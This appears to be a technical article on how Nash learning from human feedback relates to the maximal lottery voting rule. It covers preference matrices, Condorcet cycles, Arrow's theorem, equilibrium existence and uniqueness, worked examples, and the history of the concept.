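# Maximal lotteries and the social-choice properties of Nash-equilibrium preference alignment

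## Aggregating annotators who disagree

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Two versions of the model answer the same question, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. Training aims at the equilibrium of this game, a way of answering that no opponent can beat on average. In NLHF's plain form, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has many standards for voting rules, and they become relevant to a language model when the people who judge its answers disagree. The standards cover what should happen when a majority agrees, when two electorates merge, or when the same candidate appears on the ballot twice.

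### From comparisons to a preference matrix

A developer who has trained a model to continue text still has to steer it towards behaviour that people want, usually by collecting comparisons between responses. An annotator, a person who judges outputs for the developer, sees a prompt (a user's question, or the conversation so far) and two responses, and marks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers use comparisons because people recognize a good answer much more easily than they can write down what makes it good. Some projects ask annotators to rank several responses and then break each ranking into pairs.

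A language model generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes as it goes, so the same prompt can yield different responses. For any one prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses. Machine-learning researchers call the model in this role a policy, and voting theorists would call the distribution a lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) connects the two vocabularies. Training turns a population's preferences into a distribution over responses, and social choice theorists call a procedure of that type a probabilistic social choice function.

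Suppose every annotator could rank all the candidate responses to one prompt. The collection of these rankings is the profile. Real annotators compare only a few pairs each, so the profile is an idealization, and most training methods work from something coarser anyway: the preference matrix P. Its entry P(y ≻ y′) is the share of annotators who prefer response y to response y′, with indifference counted as half. The two entries for a pair add up to one. Often it is handier to work with the margin matrix M, the net majority for one response over another:

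M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y) = 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1

If 60 per cent of annotators prefer y to y′, then M(y, y′) is 0.2 and M(y′, y) is −0.2.

P omits some of the information in the profile. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses a ≻ b ≻ c and the other half rank them c ≻ b ≻ a. Every entry of P is then one half. The entries are the same if half rank them b ≻ a ≻ c and the other half c ≻ a ≻ b, even though b is everyone's middle choice in the first population and everyone's first or last choice in the second. P also omits how strongly annotators prefer one response to another.

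Standard practice treats conflicting labels as noisy measurements of one shared answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, this has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. When judgments vary with background and culture, there may be no shared answer. A procedure that still outputs one resolves the disagreement by some rule, whether or not its designers chose that rule deliberately.

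### Cycles, winners and the Smith set

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a small case in which three people rank the colours red (R), blue (B) and green (G). Ana's ranking is R ≻ B ≻ G, Bob's is G ≻ R ≻ B, and Carla's is B ≻ G ≻ R. Ana and Bob both prefer red to blue. Ana and Carla both prefer blue to green. Bob and Carla both prefer green to red. So two thirds of the group prefer red to blue, two thirds prefer blue to green, and two thirds prefer green to red. The margin matrix, with each row's colour set against each column's, is:

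| M | R | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| G | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Each person in the example has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when we count majorities.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response. There can be at most one, since two of them would have to beat each other, and in the colour example there is none. The Smith set extends the idea to such cases. It is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it by majority. If Ana, Bob and Carla also considered beige, and all three ranked it last, the Smith set would be red, blue and green. Where a Condorcet winner exists, the Smith set contains that response and nothing else. Exact ties complicate these definitions,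 and Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, assume them away, observing that an odd number of annotators rules them out. (The annotators must also have a strict preference on every pair.)

Majority preferences need not form a cycle. Suppose the candidate responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes responses less the further they are from it. Economists call such rankings single-peaked. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that with an odd number of voters, majority preferences over single-peaked rankings always form an ordering without cycles, with the median voter's favourite on top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates the result with three bears and the temperature of their porridge. When annotators weigh accuracy, warmth and brevity against one another, there is no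 single scale on which to order the responses, so majority preferences can cycle.

### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

The established route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response y a single score r(y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

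Equal scores predict an even split among annotators, and a lead of about 2.2 predicts that nine in ten will prefer the higher-scoring response. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers then have the model generate responses, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the limit, this adjustment puts all the probability on the top-scoring response. With unlimited data and no constraint on the scores, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda score, which is a response's average probability of winning against a comparison response.

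Giving each colour a single score cannot express a cycle, because red would have to score above blue, blue above green, and green above red. If each pair of colours comes up equally often, the best fit to Ana, Bob and Carla's choices gives all three colours the same score and predicts an even split on pairs where the group divides two to one.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed the game as an alternative in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They first fit a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′) directly. Because the model doesn't score each response separately, it can represent cycles in the annotators' choices. They then set two policies, π and π′, against each other. Each generates a response to the same prompt, π receives the probability that annotators prefer its response, and π′ receives one minus that probability. Training looks for the policy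 π that does best against its most damaging opponent.

The two players' payoffs always add up to one. Subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Shi and colleagues note that a constant shift of this kind doesn't change the solution. Doubling the shifted payoff doesn't change it either, and gives the margin M. A pure strategy is a single response played every time, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over responses, so every policy is either a pure or a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own.

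In the colour example, every pure strategy loses to another by a margin of 1/3, as in rock-paper-scissors. For instance, a player who always answers "red" loses to one who always answers "green". A player who instead gives each colour with probability 1/3 has an expected margin of (0 − 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 0 against "red", and also zero against "blue" and "green". If both players do this, neither can gain by switching.

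John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and that each player's equilibrium strategy secures at least that player's equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. The first player's equilibrium payoff is called the value of the game. Here the value must be zero because both players choose from the same responses and face the same margins. If one player could secure a positive expected margin, so could the other, which is impossible because their payoffs sum to zero. Every profile therefore has a lottery whose expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Voting theorists call such a lottery maximal.

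In practice, developers add a penalty to either objective equal to τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy μ, typically the model before this stage of training. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that the preference model may be most accurate on responses like those μ produces, and that μ may be known to be safe. The penalized game has its own equilibrium, which need not be a maximal lottery.

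Without the penalty, the two routes can produce very different policies from the same data. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of annotators who each care about only one pair among three responses and are indifferent about the rest. The first group prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. If the first group makes up 30 per cent of the population and the others 35 per cent each, y₁ gets a slightly higher reward than its rivals, and a policy that maximizes reward gives y₁ every time. If the first group grows to just over a third and the other two shrink equally, that policy switches to y₂ every time. The equilibrium of the game moves only a little. At 30, 35 and 35 per cent, it gives y₁ and y₂ with probability 0.35 each and y₃ with probability 0.30. Munos and colleagues think this near-even mixture is better aligned with a divided population. The smoothness can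 be shown by calculation, but the claim that a mixture treats such a population better is a value judgment that needs an argument.

### Axioms and Arrow's theorem

There is usually no correct answer to check a voting rule against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. B beats A by 13 to 8 and D by 21 to 0. Adding up each candidate's votes across the three contests, as Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives B 44 and C 38. Condorcet's principle therefore elects C while Borda's elects B, and scholars still defend both.

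Social choice theorists therefore compare rules by axioms, which are requirements on how a rule's output depends on the profile. A rule satisfies an axiom only if the requirement holds for every profile the rule might face. "Elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one" is an axiom. So is anonymity, which requires the output to depend only on how many people have each ranking, not on who they are. Despite their name, axioms are open to dispute. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 theorem founded the modern field, called his own conditions value judgments, and one may reasonably reject an axiom after seeing what must be given up to satisfy it.

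Arrow asked for a procedure that turns any profile into a social ordering, a ranking of the alternatives from better to worse with ties allowed. He imposed five conditions:

- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- Its output is always an ordering, never a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the social ordering (weak Pareto).
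- There is no person whose strict preferences always become society's (nondictatorship).
- The social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

With more than two alternatives, no procedure meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except social ordering, which fails whenever majority preferences form a cycle. A reward model's scores order all responses, so any method of turning profiles into rewards must break one of the other four conditions.

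The theorem concerns orderings, whereas a deterministic policy only has to name one response. But the same difficulty arises if its choices from different sets of candidates must be consistent, as they would be if it always chose the top of a single ordering. In the colour example, a rule that follows the majority between any two colours must still return one colour when offered all three. If it returns red and blue is then withdrawn, it must switch to green, because the majority prefers green to red. Removing an option it had not chosen has therefore changed the result. The same problem occurs if its first pick is blue or green. A deterministic rule must give up this kind of consistency or one of Arrow's other conditions.

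Relaxing the requirement that social preferences form an ordering helps only a little. Allan Gibbard showed that if social indifference may be intransitive but strict social preference must still be transitive, and Arrow's other conditions stay, the only possible procedures are oligarchies, in which each member of some fixed group can veto any strict social preference. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) drops transitivity altogether and lets society choose among all lotteries over the alternatives, not just the alternatives themselves. Social preferences can then be cyclic and still have a best element, because a mixture can tie or beat every member of the cycle, as the even mixture of red, blue and green does. With both changes, exactly one anonymous procedure satisfies Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions. It compares two lotteries by their expected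 majority margin, and the lotteries it ranks best are the maximal lotteries.

The result depends on the assumption that a person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first is more likely than the second to return the alternative that the person ranks higher. Brandl and Brandt cite experimental support for this assumption, but in the standard theory people assign a utility to each alternative and compare lotteries by their average utility. Brandl and Brandt show that, if people follow the standard theory, anonymous aggregation on Arrow's terms is possible only if everyone sorts the alternatives into two classes, good and bad, and the procedure is then approval voting.

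## Maximal lotteries and the equilibrium of the preference game

To compare two lotteries p and q by expected majority margin, draw one response from each and ask a randomly chosen annotator which is better. The expected margin is the probability that the annotator prefers the response from p, minus the probability that they prefer the response from q:

pᵀMq = Σ p(y) M(y, y′) q(y′), summed over all pairs of responses y and y′

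A lottery p is maximal if pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every lottery q. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, call such lotteries "probabilistic Condorcet winners".

To check whether a lottery p is maximal, it is enough to compare it with each single response. Its expected margin against a mixture is a weighted average of its margins against single responses, so it can't lose to a mixture unless it loses to at least one of them. The condition pᵀM ≥ 0 therefore consists of one inequality for each response.

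The guarantee holds only on average over the responses that might be drawn. In the example of Ana, Bob and Carla, whichever colour the even mixture produces, two of the three people would have preferred the same other colour.

### Why a maximal lottery always exists

The existence proof outlined earlier needs only the minimax theorem and the fact that M(y, y′) = −M(y′, y). Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, writes it as a chain of equalities:

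max_p min_q pᵀMq = min_q max_p pᵀMq = min_q max_p (−qᵀMp) = −max_q min_p qᵀMp

The first equality is the minimax theorem, by which it makes no difference which player commits first. The second swaps the two lotteries, which reverses the sign of every margin. The third moves the minus sign to the front, which turns the minimum of maxima into a maximum of minima. The last expression is the first with p and q exchanged and a minus sign added. So the value of the game equals its own negative and must be zero, and any lottery p that attains the maximum is maximal.

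The proof doesn't depend on how individual annotators reach their judgments. Brandl and colleagues point out that the rule is still well defined when people's preferences are incomplete or even cyclic. The proof requires a finite set of responses, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues ensure by considering only responses up to some maximum length.

### The payoff in NLHF

The NLHF payoff uses P where the definition of a maximal lottery uses M. Since M = 2P − 1 and each policy's probabilities add up to one, any two policies answering one prompt satisfy

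πᵀPπ′ = 1/2 + ½ πᵀMπ′

Subtracting 1/2 from the NLHF payoff gives M/2, and this shift and rescaling don't change the solutions. The policies that solve the NLHF game for the prompt are therefore exactly the maximal lotteries. A policy wins at least half the time against every opponent exactly when its expected margin against each is at least zero.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) defines maximal lotteries directly in terms of P and adds an approximate version, which is useful because training rarely reaches the equilibrium exactly. An ε-maximal lottery has a win rate of at least 1/2 − ε against every opponent, so no opponent beats it by a margin of more than 2ε.

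The identity depends on counting indifference as half a vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues write the payoff for response a against response b as P(a ≻ b) + ½P(a ∼ b), where the first term counts annotators who strictly prefer a and the second adds half of those who are indifferent. They note that the NLHF objective contains only the first term. Munos and colleagues assume that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one, which holds only if nobody is indifferent or if P already counts indifference as half a vote.

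Leaving out the second term can reverse the result. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators prefer a to b, 20 per cent prefer b to a, and half are indifferent. If ties are split evenly, a wins by 55 to 45 and the equilibrium policy always returns a. If only strict preferences count, a scores 0.3 against b, b scores 0.2 against a, and each scores 0 against itself. Always returning a then guarantees nothing, because the opponent can also return a. The best guarantee is 0.12, which the policy achieves by returning a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6, so it returns the less popular response more often.

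Developers often know only which response an annotator picked, with no option to declare a tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that training on these picks still leads to the maximal lottery if indifferent annotators are equally likely to pick either response. They consider this assumption reasonable as long as developers shuffle the order of the two responses, since people tend to choose whatever comes first. But shuffling doesn't remove other habits. If b is the longer response in the example above and more than 60 per cent of the indifferent annotators pick it for its length, b will have a majority in the data.

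### A cycle among twelve annotators

Brandt's talk *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2022) contains an example small enough to solve by hand. Of twelve annotators, four rank a ≻ b ≻ c, three rank b ≻ c ≻ a, and five rank c ≻ a ≻ b. Nine of the twelve prefer a to b, seven prefer b to c, and eight prefer c to a, so the majorities form a cycle. The margins are (9 − 3)/12 = 1/2, (7 − 5)/12 = 1/6 and (8 − 4)/12 = 1/3:

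| M | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/2 | −1/3 |
| b | −1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| c | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |

A lottery with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c has these expected margins against the three single responses:

- against a: −½ p_b + ⅓ p_c
- against b: ½ p_a − ⅙ p_c
- against c: −⅓ p_a + ⅙ p_b

A maximal lottery's margins against a, b and c are all nonnegative. The average of these margins, weighted by p_a, p_b and p_c, is the lottery's margin against itself, which is zero. So the margin must be zero against every response with positive probability.

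All three responses have positive probability. If p_a were zero, the margin against b could be non-negative only if p_c were also zero. The lottery would then always return b, which loses to a. Because the preferences form a cycle, the same argument shows that p_b and p_c are positive. Setting all three margins to zero gives p_b = 2p_a and p_c = 3p_a. Since the probabilities sum to one, the maximal lottery is (1/6, 1/3, 1/2).

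The same steps solve any three-way cycle. If a beats b by α, b beats c by β, and c beats a by γ, the three equations become αp_b = γp_c, αp_a = βp_c and γp_a = βp_b. They hold when

p_a : p_b : p_c = β : γ : α

Each response's probability is thus proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margins add up to one, so they equal the probabilities. Response a has probability 1/6, the margin by which b beats c; b has 1/3, the margin by which c beats a; and c has 1/2, the margin by which a beats b. The same rule gives the mixture of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 that Munos and colleagues found for their three groups of annotators.

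Although a wins the most lopsided contest, it gets the lowest probability. The size of that win mainly makes b a liability, because an opponent can exploit b by returning a. The lottery therefore needs enough of c, which beats a, to offset b's loss to a.

The maximal lottery in a three-way cycle depends only on the ratios between the margins. Brandt's *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics* uses a matrix in which every margin is twice as large, and its maximal lottery is again (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Dividing the margins by ten would not change it either, so a population that is almost evenly split on every pair can have the same maximal lottery as one with large majorities.

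If each pair comes up equally often in the twelve annotators' comparisons, a and c both have a Borda score of 13/24 and b has 10/24. A reward model fitted to these comparisons ties a with c, although two thirds of the annotators prefer c to a, and a policy that maximizes the reward never returns b. The maximal lottery returns b a third of the time, because b is the only response that beats c.

### Three ways to reach the lottery

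When the candidate responses are few enough to list, we can find a maximal lottery directly by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. We choose probabilities p and a number v to make v as large as possible while keeping the expected margin against each single response at or above v. The existence proof shows that the largest possible v is zero. Standard solvers do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Brandt adds that the task is among the hardest in that class, because a fast way to find maximal lotteries could be turned into a fast way to solve any other problem in it.

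The size of the matrix limits this method. With 1,000 candidates, it must cover 499,500 pairs. A model that composes a response from twenty pieces of text, each drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁹⁴ possible responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for open-ended text, NLHF approaches its equilibrium by self-play, training a policy against opponents generated from its own successive versions.

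Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, described an early form of this, in which two copies of a learning algorithm play each other and adapt to the results. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the symmetry of the game to prove that one copy playing itself is enough. Maura-Rivero and colleagues implement that method as a loop. The current policy generates several responses to a prompt. Each response's reward is the average probability that annotators prefer it to the others in the batch. A reinforcement learning step then makes responses with high rewards more likely, and the loop repeats with the new policy. At the end, the procedure returns a uniform mixture of all the policies it went through.

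The mixture works because the learner's regret limits how far any response can beat it. Regret is how much more the learner could have scored over the whole run by returning the best single response every time. Scores are margins, and a policy's margin against itself is zero, so the learner scores zero in every round. If its regret after T rounds is R, then no single response has a total margin above R against the T policies, so none beats the average policy by more than R/T. No-regret learning algorithms make R/T shrink towards zero, so the average policy gets as close to maximal as desired.

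The individual policies can keep circling. In the colour example, a policy that returns too much red makes green profitable, the growing share of green makes blue profitable, and blue in turn makes red profitable again. For multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method, the current policy doesn't converge even in symmetric zero-sum games like this one. A developer who relies on the guarantee therefore has to save the successive policies and pick one at random for each answer. (Averaging the numerical parameters of several networks into one network is a different operation, and it doesn't in general produce the average of their output distributions.)

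Munos and colleagues consider storing past policies a serious burden for large language models. Their algorithm Nash-MD avoids this because the final policy itself converges, at least when the algorithm can set the probability of each response separately. However, it converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. They also tried Nash-EMA, which approximates the mixture of past policies with an opponent whose parameters are a running average of past ones.

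A physical procedure can produce the lottery without a computer or a preference matrix. It comes from the paper behind Brandt's talk, *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021). Fill an urn with balls, each labelled with one of the candidates, in any proportions. Then repeat the following round:

1. A randomly selected voter draws two balls and says which candidate they prefer. That candidate is the winner of the round.
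2. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and puts both balls back.
3. With some small probability r, someone draws one ball and gives it a random label.

The urn tends towards a maximal lottery because a candidate's share of the balls tends to grow when its expected margin against the urn's current contents is positive, and to shrink when that margin is negative. The urn gains a ball for candidate i when the voter draws i together with some j and prefers i, and it loses one when the voter prefers j. If i's share is p_i, the expected net change in i's balls per round is 2p_i Σ_j M(i, j) p_j, leaving the random relabelling aside. At the lottery (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) for the twelve annotators, all three margins are zero, so the shares have no tendency to move.

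Without the random relabelling, candidates would disappear from the urn by chance, one by one, until every ball carried the same label. Relabelling also damps the circling. In an idealized version of the process with infinitely many balls, Brandl and Brandt find that the contents can orbit the maximal lottery forever if r is zero, but settle at a point near it if r is positive. Their main theorem is that if r is small enough and the real, finite urn is large enough, its contents are close to a maximal lottery in all but a small fraction of rounds, whatever they were at the start.

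In one of Brandl and Brandt's simulations, 900 voters choose among three candidates, and the Condorcet winner beats each of the others by two to one. The urn holds 50 balls and r is 0.02. From round 177 on, at least 45 of the balls carry the Condorcet winner's label in all but three rounds. Only 160 voters have taken part by round 177. The process takes longer when majority preferences are cyclic, and for a four-candidate profile whose maximal lottery is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2, 0), Brandl and Brandt used 50,000 balls and ten million rounds. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns the long run and that early winners can be poor choices.

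A variation on the urn shows how the maximal lottery differs from Borda's rule, which underlies reward models. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each candidate and nobody relabels them, each candidate wins rounds in proportion to its Borda score. Voters answer the same kind of question in both versions, but Borda scores measure success against a fixed set of opponents, while the maximal lottery emerges when the opponents change with the results.

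### Why the identity needs an unrestricted policy

So far the game has concerned a single prompt, but Munos and colleagues define the payoff as an average over prompts, each weighted by how often it occurs. If the policy can choose its lottery for each prompt independently, an equilibrium policy still uses a maximal lottery at every prompt. If it used a lottery that was not maximal at some prompt, another lottery would beat it there. An opponent could use that other lottery at this prompt and copy the policy everywhere else, tying on all the other prompts and winning overall, which contradicts the equilibrium. The argument requires that the prompt has a positive probability of occurring, which Munos and colleagues assume.

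For the equilibrium to match the maximal lottery at every prompt, the policy must also be able to change its behaviour at one prompt without changing it at others. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one can alter its answers to others. Suppose two prompts are equally common and a limited model must answer both formally or both casually. For the first prompt, 90 per cent of annotators prefer the formal answer, a margin of 0.8. For the second, 60 per cent prefer the casual answer, a margin of 0.2. On average, "always formal" beats "always casual" by (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3, so the equilibrium is always formal, whereas the maximal lottery for the second prompt would always return the casual answer. If the second prompt made up more than 80 per cent of the traffic, the equilibrium would switch to casual for both, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

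Dudík and colleagues analyse this restricted case in general. They take a given set of policies, treat each policy as a single response, and build a margin matrix from the average results of each policy against every other. This matrix always has a maximal lottery, but the lottery is a probability distribution over whole policies, and it is only guaranteed to beat or tie the policies in the set. The distribution is needed because a set of networks usually doesn't contain the mixtures of its members, and without mixtures there may be no equilibrium.

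Large language models are far more flexible than the two-style model, so the prompt-by-prompt identity may be a good approximation for them. How good depends on how freely training can change a model's answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to other prompts. Halpern and colleagues state the identity only for a fixed prompt with finitely many candidate responses and no regularization.

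### Rediscoveries

In 1965, the French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a randomized Condorcet winner as a way around Condorcet's cycles, in the proceedings of two summer seminars on mathematics and the social sciences. His payoffs differed from those in NLHF. According to Brandl and colleagues, he used only the sign of each margin, so a response scored 1 for any majority win and −1 for any loss, whether the vote was 51 to 49 or unanimous.

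Peter Fishburn, an American decision theorist, arrived at the concept independently in 1984, studied it in more detail and named it the "maximal lottery". His broader version allows any odd function f of the margins, that is, any function with f(−x) = −f(x). Such a function preserves the symmetry between the two players, so the existence proof works without changes. The choice of function can change the lottery considerably. For the twelve annotators, the margins themselves give (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Their signs give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because every win counts the same, and their cubes give (1/36, 2/9, 3/4). Today, "maximal lottery" without qualification normally refers to the version with plain margins, which is the one that corresponds to NLHF.

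In the early 1990s several groups reached the idea by studying tournaments, in which every pair of competitors has a winner and the size of the win is not recorded. David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan studied optimal play in a generalized form of rock-paper-scissors. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton studied the set of alternatives that the optimal strategy uses, which they called the bipartisan set, a term suggested by the economist Roger Myerson. The name refers to two parties choosing platforms before an election. The right payoff is the sign of the margin if a party cares only about winning, and the margin itself if it wants as many votes as possible. NLHF trains policies to act like these vote-maximizing parties. Bhaskar Dutta and Laslier later extended the bipartisan set to margins and called the result the essential set.

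Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover examined the rule as a practical election method in 1992, calling it the "game theory procedure". Like Kreweras, they used only the signs of the majority margins. They thought nothing could be fairer than such a lottery but were unsure whether the public would accept so much reliance on chance. In 2010, Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen proposed the version that uses the margins themselves, calling it the "game theory method". They recommended it for practical use and thought it was probably easier to implement than instant-runoff voting.

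In machine learning, the concept first appeared in work on dueling bandits, where an algorithm learns which of several actions is best by repeatedly trying two and observing which one wins. A search engine choosing between two orderings of its results is a typical case. Earlier methods had usually assumed that one action beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues dropped the assumption and aimed for what they called a von Neumann winner, which is a maximal lottery over actions or, as in the restricted case above, over policies. (Readers who consult their paper should know that its "preference matrix" contains margins, not probabilities.)

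*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) used the same kind of equilibrium to rate AI agents. Its method, Nash averaging, starts from a table of results between agents, or between agents and tasks, and computes the equilibrium of the corresponding game. Each agent's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mixture, so the lottery supplies weights for scoring agents and does not need to be sampled. If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that this choice is always unique and assigns both players the same strategy when the game is symmetric.

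Work on language models then used several names for this solution. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) both sought the von Neumann winner, while Munos and colleagues wrote of the Nash equilibrium of a preference model. *A Minimaximalist Approach* called its target the Minimax Winner and credited the idea to social choice theory, so the connection with voting was not entirely new when Maura-Rivero and colleagues published their paper in January 2025. They proved that NLHF's solution is the maximal lottery, using the voting theorists' name for it, and argued for NLHF based on that rule's known properties. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also credits *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* with the explicit link.

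Later work treats the identity as established. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents RLHF as Borda's voting rule and NLHF as the maximal lottery rule.

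## Uniqueness and support of the equilibrium

The minimax theorem guarantees at least one maximal lottery for each prompt but allows several. If a prompt has only two responses and annotators split evenly between them, every margin is zero, so always returning either response is maximal, and so is every mixture of the two. Any mixture of maximal lotteries is also maximal, because its margin against any response is an average of their margins. A prompt therefore has either one maximal lottery or infinitely many.

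There can be several maximal lotteries even when no two responses tie. Suppose twelve people rank red, blue and green, four of them like Ana, four like Bob and four like Carla. We then add yellow, which eight of the twelve prefer to red, while seven prefer blue to yellow and seven prefer green to yellow. Yellow's margins against red, blue and green are 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. These add up to zero, so yellow ties with the even mixture of the other three, and that mixture stays maximal. A lottery that returns red with probability 1/5, blue with 2/5 and yellow with 2/5 also has a margin of zero against all four colours, so it is maximal too. The maximal lotteries are these two and all mixtures of them, which form a line segment. With more responses, the set can be a polygon or a higher-dimensional shape with flat sides.

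Any two maximal lotteries tie with each other, so the game gives no reason to choose one over another. The people who read the answers may still have a reason to prefer one, since green has probability 1/3 at one end of the segment and zero at the other.

### Odd numbers of annotators

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1997), in *A Theorem on Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved that such a game has exactly one equilibrium if every payoff is an odd integer, except the zeros on the diagonal, where both players choose the same response. Suppose n annotators each have a strict preference on every pair, and k of them prefer y to y′. The majority for y is k − (n − k) = 2k − n votes, which is odd whenever n is odd. These vote counts are n times the margins in M, so they give the same solutions. An odd number of annotators with strict preferences therefore always has a unique maximal lottery,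 even if those preferences are not transitive. But if one annotator is indifferent about one pair, the count for that pair is even and the theorem no longer applies.

A short argument shows why parity matters. Let S be the set of responses that have positive probability in at least one maximal lottery. By averaging maximal lotteries, we can find one, p, that uses all of S. Any maximal lottery q ties with p, so, by the averaging argument used earlier for the three-way cycle, its margin is zero against every response in S. If V(y, x) is the majority for y over x in votes, then for each response x in S

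Σ q(y) V(y, x) = 0, summed over the responses y in S

Any solution of these equations in rational numbers can be scaled to whole numbers, at least one of which is odd. If every V(y, x) with y ≠ x is odd, the equation for x implies that the numbers for the other responses have an even sum, so the number for x is odd exactly when the total is odd. This holds for every x, and at least one number is odd, so the total and all the numbers are odd. Odd numbers have an odd total only when there is an odd number of them, so S has an odd number of members.

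Now suppose there were two maximal lotteries. Since the equations have integer coefficients, there would be two with rational probabilities. Subtracting a suitable multiple of one from the other would give a nonzero solution that assigns zero to some response. This is a contradiction, because every number in a scaled solution must be odd and zero is even.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The earlier three-way cycle with twelve annotators has majorities of six, two and four votes, all even, but still has only one maximal lottery. *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Le Breton, 2006) extends the theorem to a wider class of integer payoffs.

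The preference model in NLHF outputs real numbers instead of vote counts, so it matters more how unusual multiple solutions are. They require some group with an even number of responses whose block of the margin matrix has determinant zero. For a group of two this means M(a, b) = 0, and for a group of four it means

M(a, b)M(c, d) − M(a, c)M(b, d) + M(a, d)M(b, c) = 0

The four colours satisfy this equation exactly, and almost any small change to their margins would break it. Brandl and colleagues show that the profiles with a unique maximal lottery form an open and dense set. A small enough change to such a profile preserves uniqueness, and there are profiles with only one maximal lottery arbitrarily close to every profile with several. Small even-numbered groups still tie often. If each of ten annotators chose between two responses by tossing a fair coin, they would split evenly about a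 quarter of the time.

### The bipartisan set and the essential set

The original bipartisan set is the support of the equilibrium (the responses played with positive probability) in the game where every majority win scores 1 and every loss scores −1. Both scores are odd, so this game has a unique equilibrium whenever no pair is tied, even if the number of annotators is even. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) credits two groups with independent proofs of this special case.

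With margins as payoffs, there may be several equilibria. Dutta and Laslier (1999), in *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*, therefore defined the essential set as the set of responses that have positive probability in at least one equilibrium. This is the set S above. They also defined a sign essential set, which uses only the signs of the margins and counts ties as zero. Many authors now use "bipartisan set" for the version with margins too, and below the term refers to that version unless signs are mentioned.

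The two versions can select different responses. Suppose one of the twelve people, who ranks red first and yellow second, swaps them, so that nine now prefer yellow to red. This changes no signs, so the equilibrium of the sign game is still the even mixture of red, blue and green. With margins, there is now a unique maximal lottery, which returns red with probability 1/6, blue with 1/2 and yellow with 1/3. Green has probability zero, although it beats both red and yellow and yellow beats only red. This is because half of the lottery is blue, which beats green by 1/3 but yellow by only 1/6. If someone had instead moved red above yellow, the even mixture of red, blue and green would have been the unique maximal lottery. Near a tie, one annotator can therefore change a response's probability a great deal.

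### How many responses a mixed policy uses

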